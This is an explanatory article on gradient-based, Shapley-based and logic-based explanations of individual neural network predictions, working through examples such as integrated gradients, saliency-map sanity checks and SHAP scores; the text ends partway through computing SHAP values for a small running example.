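# Gradient, Shapley and Logic-Based Explanations of Deep Network Predictions

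## What it means to explain one prediction

A neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into an output, such as a label for a photograph or a risk score for a patient. Training on examples sets the constants in its formula. Anyone with access to a trained network can evaluate that formula, but in a large network it has so many terms that nobody can tell from it why a particular photograph got its label. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for finding the reason, including three families that explain a single prediction in terms of parts of the input. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each part. Shapley methods divide the output among the parts, as a payoff is divided among the players of a game. Logic-based methods find a set of parts that provably determines the output.

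*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a medical case that shows one reason to explain individual predictions. Neural networks predicted which pneumonia patients would do badly, and they were far more accurate than traditional methods. But the training data contained a misleading pattern: patients with a history of asthma died less often, because their higher risk meant they got quicker and closer care. A network that has learned this pattern gives asthma patients a low risk score, and testing its accuracy on similar data doesn't reveal the problem. A doctor who learned that asthma had lowered the score would notice the mistake at once.

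### What a network computes

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define a neural network as a function f that maps n input numbers to m output numbers. Each input variable is called a feature. In an image a feature is usually a pixel, in a text it is a token (a word or a piece of one), and in a table it is a column such as age or blood pressure. Every feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use "instance" to mean an input that assigns a value to every feature, together with the model's output for that input. An explanation always concerns a particular model and instance.

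Layers of small computing units, called neurons, connect the network's input to its output. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a connection weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. (Connection weights are constants of the network, distinct from the weights that an explanation gives to features.) The neuron then passes the sum through an activation function. Without this function, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, however many layers it had.

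A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = z if z ≥ 0, and 0 if z < 0.

So ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes the bias as a threshold. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −5 outputs zero until the weighted sum of its inputs passes 5, and then its output rises by the same amount as the sum.

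Part of a small network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use for illustration shows the arithmetic. It has two features, x1 and x2, and computes

z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2).

For the input (1, 0), z1 and z2 both equal 1, so y = 1 + 3 = 4. Networks in practical use can have millions of neurons in many layers. "Deep" means only that a network has more than one layer between input and output. Donner and colleagues note that current frontier models still use the core ideas of these simple networks.

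A classifier network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step, softmax, usually converts the scores into probabilities. The choice of which number to explain matters, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw class score. In a regression model, the output number is itself the prediction.

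### Gradients

The derivative of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per feature. In the small network above, raising x1 from 1 to 1.1 raises y from 4 to 4.4, a rate of 4. Raising x2 from 0 to 0.1 lowers y from 4 to 3.8, a rate of −2. The gradient at (1, 0) is therefore (4, −2). In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) use the gradient itself as an explanation, in which the sign of each entry gives the direction the prediction moves as the feature increases, and its size gives the strength of the feature's influence.

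Backpropagation computes the same numbers without nudging the features one at a time. It works backwards from the output, multiplying rates along the way (the chain rule of calculus). Here y changes by 1 for each unit of z1 and by 3 for each unit of z2. Both z1 and z2 change by 1 for each unit of x1, which gives 1×1 + 3×1 = 4. For x2 the rates are 1 and −1, which gives 1×1 + 3×(−1) = −2. A ReLU neuron's rate is 1 if its input is positive and 0 if its input is negative.

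Training depends on this procedure to compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to its connection weights. The tutorial *Backpropagation and PyTorch* (2025) explains that the saving is so large because one forward pass and one backward pass yield all the derivatives, whereas nudging would take an extra forward pass for every weight. To explain a prediction, Simonyan and colleagues kept the weights fixed at their trained values and ran the backward pass all the way to the pixels.

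### One prediction, after training

Some neural networks have a built-in module that produces an explanation along with each prediction. Camburu describes one in which the module picks out a few words of the input and passes only those to the part that predicts. Designers have to plan for the module before training, and it can change how well the network does its task. Post-hoc methods instead explain a trained network without changing it. The gradient, Shapley and logic-based methods compared here are all post-hoc.

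The methods also differ in the access they require. Some Shapley methods require only submitting inputs to the network and collecting its outputs. Gradient methods require the network's internal formula, as do logic-based methods if their guarantees are to cover untested inputs.

A global explanation describes the behaviour of a whole model, while a local one concerns a single prediction. Baehrens and colleagues give an example from drug discovery in which the two differ. Their model, a Gaussian process classifier rather than a neural network, predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Across the test compounds, the presence of an epoxide, a small reactive ring, tended to push the prediction towards "mutagenic". For almost all the steroids that contained an epoxide, however, the gradient for that feature was just below zero. Toxicologists had known since the 1980s that steroids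 are immune to the mutagenic effect of epoxides. A global ranking of features would have listed epoxides as a warning sign and misled anyone looking at a steroid.

The same contrast exists for image networks. Simonyan and colleagues generated an artificial picture that gets a high score for a class, which shows what the network has learned about that class in general. They also computed a local explanation, a saliency map that shows which pixels in a given photograph most influence its score.

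Researchers can trace an output to input features (feature attribution), to the training examples that shaped the model (data attribution), or to neurons, layers or larger circuits inside the network (component attribution, a main branch of mechanistic interpretability). In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that all three use much the same techniques, including Shapley values and gradients. Even so, a list of influential pixels does not show the steps by which the network combined them.

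A local explanation also describes the model, whose predictions may be wrong. Baehrens and colleagues point out that their method applies to mistaken predictions as well as correct ones, since it concerns only the label that the model produced. Camburu distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately describe how the model reached its output, from correct explanations, which give a sound argument for the right answer. In the pneumonia case, a faithful explanation would cite asthma as a reason for low risk, which would be medically false.

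### Three questions and three formats

A prediction may have more than one valid explanation, and the families of methods need not be competing to find the same one. Camburu illustrates this with a made-up model of film reviews. The model gives a review a score of 0.9 if it contains "very good". Otherwise it gives 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7. One can argue that "nice" is the whole reason, because that word alone triggers the score, or that "good" deserves some credit, because without "nice" the score would have dropped only to 0.6. Shapley values give 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", whereas a search for a smallest sufficient set of words returns only "nice". The results differ even though every step of the model is known, because the two methods answer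 different questions.

Each family of methods explains a different aspect of a prediction. Gradient methods measure the output's sensitivity to a feature, which is how much a small change in the feature would change the output. Integrated gradients, a later refinement, adds up these sensitivities along a path. Shapley methods divide credit for the output among the features, taking into account that features act together. Logic-based methods identify a set of features that suffices to fix the output, so that no change to the remaining features could alter it. An abductive explanation is such a set from which no feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee.

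Létoffé and colleagues sort explanations into feature attribution and feature selection. Attribution gives every feature a number for its importance to the prediction, while selection only names some of the features. They read a selection as the answer to a "Why?" question: if these features have these values, the prediction is the one observed. Gradient and Shapley methods perform attribution, and logic-based methods perform selection.

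In practice an explanation reaches its reader in one of three formats:

- **Weights** are numbers, one for each feature, usually with a sign that shows whether the feature pushed the output up or down.
- **A ranked list** puts the features in order of importance and leaves out the distances between them. People commonly make one by sorting weights.
- **A subset** names certain features and omits the rest, with no order among those it names.

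In Camburu's example, a model gives "The movie was very good" four stars. One explanation assigns a weight of 3 to "good" and 1 to "very", and another gives the two words as a subset. A ranked list would put "good" first and "very" second.

### Where the three families came from

Gradient methods descend from sensitivity analysis, in which statisticians measured how far a fitted result shifts when they remove a data point. Baehrens and colleagues instead moved the data point slightly and measured the change in the prediction. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized in the 1980s, made this change quick to compute for deep networks. Shapley methods come from cooperative game theory, the study of groups whose members can gain by acting together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical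 Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Political scientists have used it to measure voting power (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024, *Towards trustable SHAP scores*). Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to machine-learning predictions in 2010, and Lundberg and Lee popularized it in 2017 with the tool SHAP. Logic-based methods draw on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would entail it, and on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. The first logic-based papers on machine-learning models date from 2018 and 2019.

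### The running example

A network with two features is small enough to work through by hand with all three kinds of method. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and let the output be

f(x1, x2) = −1/2 + (3/2)x1 + 2·ReLU(x2 − 2x1).

The network has one ReLU neuron, with a connection weight of −2 for x1, a connection weight of 1 for x2 and no bias. The output is twice the value of that neuron, plus 3/2 times x1, minus 1/2. There are only four possible inputs:

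| x1 | x2 | x2 − 2x1 | ReLU(x2 − 2x1) | f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is the one in the last row, f(1, 1) = 1. Because this is a regression model, we have to define when two predictions count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues draw the same table as a regression tree (a sequence of tests on the features that ends in a number). They use strict equality, so the prediction stays the same only if the output is exactly 1.

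The four outputs come from a family of tables that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) designed to expose faults in SHAP scores, in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. The tables have outputs 1 − 6α, 1 + 2α, 1 and 1, and the one above sets α = 1/4. This makes the example useful for showing how the methods disagree, but it is not evidence of how often they disagree on networks that people actually use.

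The table does not determine the network's output between its rows. At x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1, the formula would give −1/2 + 3/4 + 2·ReLU(0) = 1/4, but another network could match all four rows and give a different value there. The features take only the values 0 and 1 unless a method needs points in between, as gradient methods do.

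## Gradient methods: explaining by sensitivity

Gradients are quick to compute, since backpropagation needs only one forward and one backward pass, however many features there are. The derivatives are exact apart from rounding, so nobody has to estimate them from a sample of altered inputs. The procedure works on any network that backpropagation can train. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who build linear models regularly multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what drove a prediction. The gradient is a deep network's nearest equivalent to those coefficients.

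### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of a pixel's coefficient shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, but near a given image x⁰ a linear formula approximates its class score S:

S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰), where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x⁰.

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and its coefficients are the entries of the gradient. A saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry at the position of its pixel. A colour pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue, so the map shows the largest of their absolute values. Bright spots mark the pixels where a very small change would move the score most. The map doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall, because taking absolute values removes the signs.

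Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether the maps can locate objects. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without giving it the objects' positions. They used each saliency map to pick out pixels that probably belonged to the object, gave these to a segmentation program, and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, this method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning entry, which was trained on marked object positions, had an error rate of 29.9%. Their own entry from the year before was also trained on marked positions but did worse than the saliency method, with 50.0%. The gradient therefore contained information about where the object was.

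### Gradient times input, and saturation

A derivative leaves out how large the feature's own value is. Gradient times input multiplies the two. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, write the score of feature i as

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is the feature's exact contribution to the weighted sum. On images, this product gives sharper pictures than the gradient alone, and it keeps the sign. However, a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark. In a nonlinear network, the scores need not add up to any particular value.

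Both methods fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one feature and one ReLU neuron:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

In a model with a single feature x, suppose the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. This flattening of the output is called saturation. It also affects classifiers that are already nearly certain, since a probability close to 1 hardly responds to small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. They call this requirement sensitivity, and the plain gradient violates it.

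### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a network function F, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α increases from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the saturation example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the feature's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

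This agreement holds in general. To see why, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores IGᵢ(x). So the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but the line normally crosses these at isolated points, which don't affect the integral.

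Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for image networks, and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text networks. They advise choosing a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to nearly the whole output being explained. The scores depend on which baseline is chosen.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. In the saturation example, the derivative is 1 at two of the five points x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Because of completeness, a user can check the estimate by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the two outputs, and add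 points if they disagree.

In the running example, f(x1, x2) = −1/2 + (3/2)x1 + 2·ReLU(x2 − 2x1), the neuron's input at (1, 1) is −1, so the neuron is off and the gradient is (3/2, 0). On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α, so the neuron's input is −α and it stays off. The derivatives are therefore 3/2 and 0 at every point after the start. Since each feature changes by 1, the integrated gradients are also (3/2, 0). They add up to 3/2, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 − (−1/2).

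### The argument from axioms

Completeness alone doesn't single out one method, since a rule could give the entire difference to the first feature. Sundararajan and colleagues chose to argue from axioms because they saw no reliable way to test scores by experiment. If an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie in the explanation method, or the network may really rely on something odd. Besides completeness, they ask for these properties:

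- **Implementation invariance**: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if their internal formulas differ.
- **Dummy**: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of 0.
- **Linearity**: if a network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two other networks, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

They cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, from research on how to share the costs of a project. It implies that any method with these properties and completeness must integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, or average the results from several such paths.

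The choice of path can change the scores greatly. In the running example, a path could first raise x2 from 0 to 1 and then raise x1. The first step takes the output from −1/2 to 3/2 and the second lowers it to 1, so x2 scores 2 and x1 scores −1/2. The scores again add up to 3/2, but now x2 gets the credit and x1 counts against the output.

The argument for the straight line is symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function. The proof doesn't exclude averages over several paths, such as Shapley values with a baseline, which average over paths that change one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one method's result to the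 other's is "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) later gave other sets of axioms that characterize integrated gradients.

The method has also helped developers find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they had different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which had not fully combined information about atoms with information about their bonds. In a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, the scores showed that the word "charles" pushed the prediction towards yes or no. The network had evidently learned an accidental association from its training data.

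### Other changes to the recipe

Several popular methods modify the gradient instead of integrating it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the formulas for some of them. To reduce the speckle in many saliency maps, SmoothGrad averages the explanations computed for many copies of the input, each with random noise added. If the input lies in a flat region, SmoothGrad can detect a slope outside that region only if the noise is large enough to move some copies onto the slope. In the saturation example, some of the noisy copies of x = 2 would have to fall below 1.

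Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by replacing negative rates with zero at every ReLU neuron. The resulting images are clean and detailed, but they no longer show the derivative of the network's output.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer of an image network. These are coarse grids that record where in the image the network has detected various patterns. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map's values. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The resulting heatmap shows regions rather than individual pixels. Guided Grad-CAM restores the fine detail by multiplying this heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation.

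Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT pass shares of the output back through the network one layer at a time. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity for the input with its activity for the baseline and uses the ratio of the two changes, output change over input change, in place of the derivative. This deals with saturation in a single backward pass, because a large step can cross a flat region. Its disadvantage is that the chain rule doesn't hold for such ratios, so the scores can depend on how someone wrote the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two networks:

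ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The two networks have the same output for every input. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Between the baseline and this input, the input to the first network's outer neuron rises from −1 to 1 while the neuron's output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2. DeepLIFT's standard rule therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1, giving scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, the outer neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient times input all agree on a linear model with a zero baseline, so disagreements of this kind arise from nonlinearity.

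### Scrambling the network

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues built a test on this idea. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input, and compared the new explanation with the original at each stage. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network that they scrambled in 17 blocks, and on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

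When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights block by block, starting from the top, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After many blocks had been randomized, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score resembled the original. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from the baseline, so the bird's shape remains visible even when the gradient is meaningless.

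In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the prediction, and the digit also remained visible in the integrated gradients maps. An analyst who saw only these maps could have accepted them as sensible explanations. Adebayo and colleagues compare some of the methods to edge detectors, which outline the objects in a photograph without using any network.

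Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images influenced the result. When an image contains only a digit on a blank background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted both photographs for networks that had not learned the task, but only the espresso for the network that had. Guided backpropagation therefore responds to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks.

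Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the scrambling test is scored. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which does poorly on the test. They prove that a common measure of image similarity is close to its minimum when the two maps are unrelated noise. A method that produced random speckles would therefore score very well, and gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise. They also argue that a faithful explanation should partly survive the scrambling. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so the patch's score should stay near zero.

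They then ran a different test in which they replaced parts of each image with a blurred copy, starting with the parts a method had scored highest. The faster the network's score falls, the better the method has found what the network uses. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which reverses the order from the scrambling test. However, the score may fall because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted for tests of this type.

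Neither test is enough on its own to rank the methods. Despite the replies, the original warning about judging by eye still holds, because on ordinary photographs some methods produce convincing pictures whether or not the network has learned anything.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the scrambling test as a check that a method must pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image network that divides pictures into patches. The explanation maps changed a great deal after scrambling, which the paper takes as a sign that they show what the network uses. Binder and colleagues' result about noise weakens that inference.

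Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared explanations with regions that people had marked. They trained 11 image networks, with 7 million to 303 million parameters, on two sets of chest X-rays and one set of pet photographs. For a marked region of 1,000 pixels, for example, they took the 1,000 pixels with the highest scores and counted how many lay inside the region. If the pixels were ranked at random, the share inside the region would roughly equal the region's share of the image. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the 11 networks.

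| Images | Marked share of image | Saliency map | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 24.7–29.6% | 20.1–23.5% | 19.5–34.9% |
| Pets | 29.7% | 32.0–36.7% | 32.8–35.8% | 31.3–45.8% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 1.4–3.3% | 1.8–3.2% | 0.9–2.4% |

Most of these results are only slightly better than chance. The highest Grad-CAM figure for COVID-19 comes from a network whose training had not converged. Using larger networks did not help much. The largest network in a family had a significantly better result than the smaller ones in 11 of 90 statistical comparisons.

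Low overlap has more than one possible cause. The networks for collapsed lungs were fairly accurate, but Cedro and Chlebus suggest that these networks may have relied on cues outside the marked area, such as imaging artefacts. If so, a map that misses the lung could correctly describe a bad network. The marked regions in that dataset are also so small that a slight error in position counts as a complete miss.

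Cedro and Chlebus also scrambled ten randomly chosen layers in some of the networks and measured the change as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, the change was 0.998 for saliency maps, 0.994 for integrated gradients and 0.904 for Grad-CAM. For the same architecture trained from scratch, it was 0.848, 0.713 and 0.593. By this measure, all three methods depend on the learned weights. Grad-CAM's maps changed least, which fits Binder and colleagues' point that such tests favour noisy maps over smooth ones.

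In language models, gradient methods cannot score tokens directly, because a token is not a number that can change slightly. The network first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Gradient methods score these numbers and add up the scores for each token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) says integrated gradients is influential in this field because it takes little compute and satisfies certain axioms. The paper also notes that merely rephrasing a sentence can change the token scores.

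*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients with SHAP and an attention-based method on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify short texts as positive or negative. Attention is the mechanism by which the model combines information from different tokens. Integrated gradients gave the most stable results and highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Kancharla judged the explanations by inspection and reported no scores, so the comparison mainly shows which method best matches a reader's expectations, and the model might have relied on other words. The result also may not carry over to current frontier models, which are far larger than DistilBERT.

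### Small changes and large ones

A gradient is reliable only for small changes in the input. At (1, 1) in the running example, lowering x1 to 0.9 lowers the output from 1 to 0.85, as the gradient of 3/2 predicts. The prediction remains correct until x1 reaches 1/2. Below that point the ReLU neuron switches on and the output rises again, reaching 3/2 at x1 = 0. Since x1 can only be 0 or 1 in this example, the only possible change is from 1 to 0, which raises the output even though the positive gradient implies a decrease.

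Integrated gradients cover a line of inputs and account exactly for the difference in output between its two ends. But the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) misses the region where the neuron is on, so x2 gets a score of 0, even though changing x2 from 0 to 1 when x1 is 0 raises the output from −1/2 to 3/2. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not describe interactions between features or the logic that the network uses. Finding out how the output behaves away from the line requires evaluating the network on other combinations of the features.

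## Shapley methods: explaining by dividing credit

Shapley methods evaluate the network on many combinations of features, keeping some at their actual values and treating the others as absent. They suit cases where features act jointly, so that no feature has a fixed contribution of its own. In Camburu's film-review model, adding "good" first raises the score by 0.6, but adding it after "nice" changes nothing. There is no reason to prefer either order, and the Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all possible orders. The case for this rule is that it is the only one that meets a few reasonable requirements for sharing credit.

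### Cooperative games

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which assigns a number to every group of players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The marginal contribution of employee i to a group S is the profit with i minus the profit without i, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This contribution usually depends on which other employees are in S.

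Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through a game with three players. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Suppose the players arrive one at a time and each gets the increase that their arrival causes. There are six possible orders, one per column, and the last column gives the average, which is the Shapley value:

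| Player | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 32/6 |
| Player 2 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 50/6 |
| Player 3 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 68/6 |

The three averages add up to 25, the amount that all three players earn together. The usual formula gets the same result by summing over groups instead of orders. For a set N of n players,

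φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain player i. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players it is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if S has one member and 1/3 if S has two. Player 1's value is therefore 7/3 + 7/6 + 7/6 + 2/3 = 32/6.

### Four axioms and one rule

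The argument for this formula rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), or to v(N) − v(∅) if the empty group has a value other than zero. For features, this means that the scores account for the whole difference between the prediction and a reference output. It is the same property as completeness.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every group that contains neither of them get equal shares. Two features that are interchangeable in the game therefore get the same score.
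- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. A feature scores 0 if adding it never changes the value of a group.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two. If a model adds up the outputs of several networks, a user can explain each network separately and add up the scores.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The argument starts with a simple kind of game, in which a certain group earns a fixed amount if all its members are present, and nothing otherwise. Everyone outside the group is a null player and gets 0, so by efficiency the members divide the whole amount. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. The axioms therefore determine every share in such a game. Every other game is a sum of these simple games, so additivity determines the shares there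 too.

In the three-player example, the simple games for the single players have amounts of 7, 11 and 14. Players 2 and 3 earn 23 together instead of 11 + 14 = 25, so their pair has an amount of −2. The other two pairs have 0. The group of all three has −5, which brings the total to 25. Player 1's share is 7 − 5/3, or 32/6 as before.

Dropping any one of the axioms allows other rules. Without symmetry, each player could receive what they add when the players join in one fixed order, such as 1, 2, 3. Without efficiency, one could use the Banzhaf value, which gives every group the same weight. In the example, it assigns 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, which add up to 26.25, although the players earn only 25.

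### Turning a prediction into a game

A network needs a complete input, so it does not assign a value to a subset of features. Someone has to choose a value function, which defines the output when only some features are present. Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique answer only after that choice, an assumption that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes explicit. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several value functions in use and show that they can give very different scores. Two people can therefore compute Shapley values correctly for the same network and input and still disagree. Chen and colleagues add that the axioms hold for the game defined by the value function, and may not hold in the same sense for the network.

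The most influential choice comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treat each feature as a player and define

v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S = x_S].

This is the expected output for an input z that agrees with the actual input x on the features in S. The empty group is worth the average output, and the group of all features is worth the prediction. The Shapley values of this game, called SHAP scores, divide the difference between the prediction and the average output among the features.

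Lundberg and Lee arrived at this game by treating an explanation as a small model in its own right. It starts from a constant φ₀ and adds φᵢ for every feature i that is present. They showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this form, including DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. They then argued that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

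- The scores and the constant add up to the prediction.
- Missing features score 0.
- A feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same.

Sundararajan and Najmi found a mistake in this last step. Crediting each feature with the change it makes when features are added in one fixed order also meets all three conditions, so symmetry is still necessary, though Lundberg and Lee had called it redundant. The error doesn't affect Shapley's own theorem.

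Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to share credit in two small models. In one, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom to arrive adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 1. In the other, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, because only the best result counted. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This supports the claim that Shapley values match ordinary ideas of fair credit. But the participants knew exactly how both models worked, so the result doesn't show that the scores help anyone understand an unfamiliar network.

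### SHAP scores for the running example

In the running example, the prediction to explain is f(1, 1) = 1. Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The four groups then have these values:

| Features fixed at 1 | Possible outputs | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| x1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

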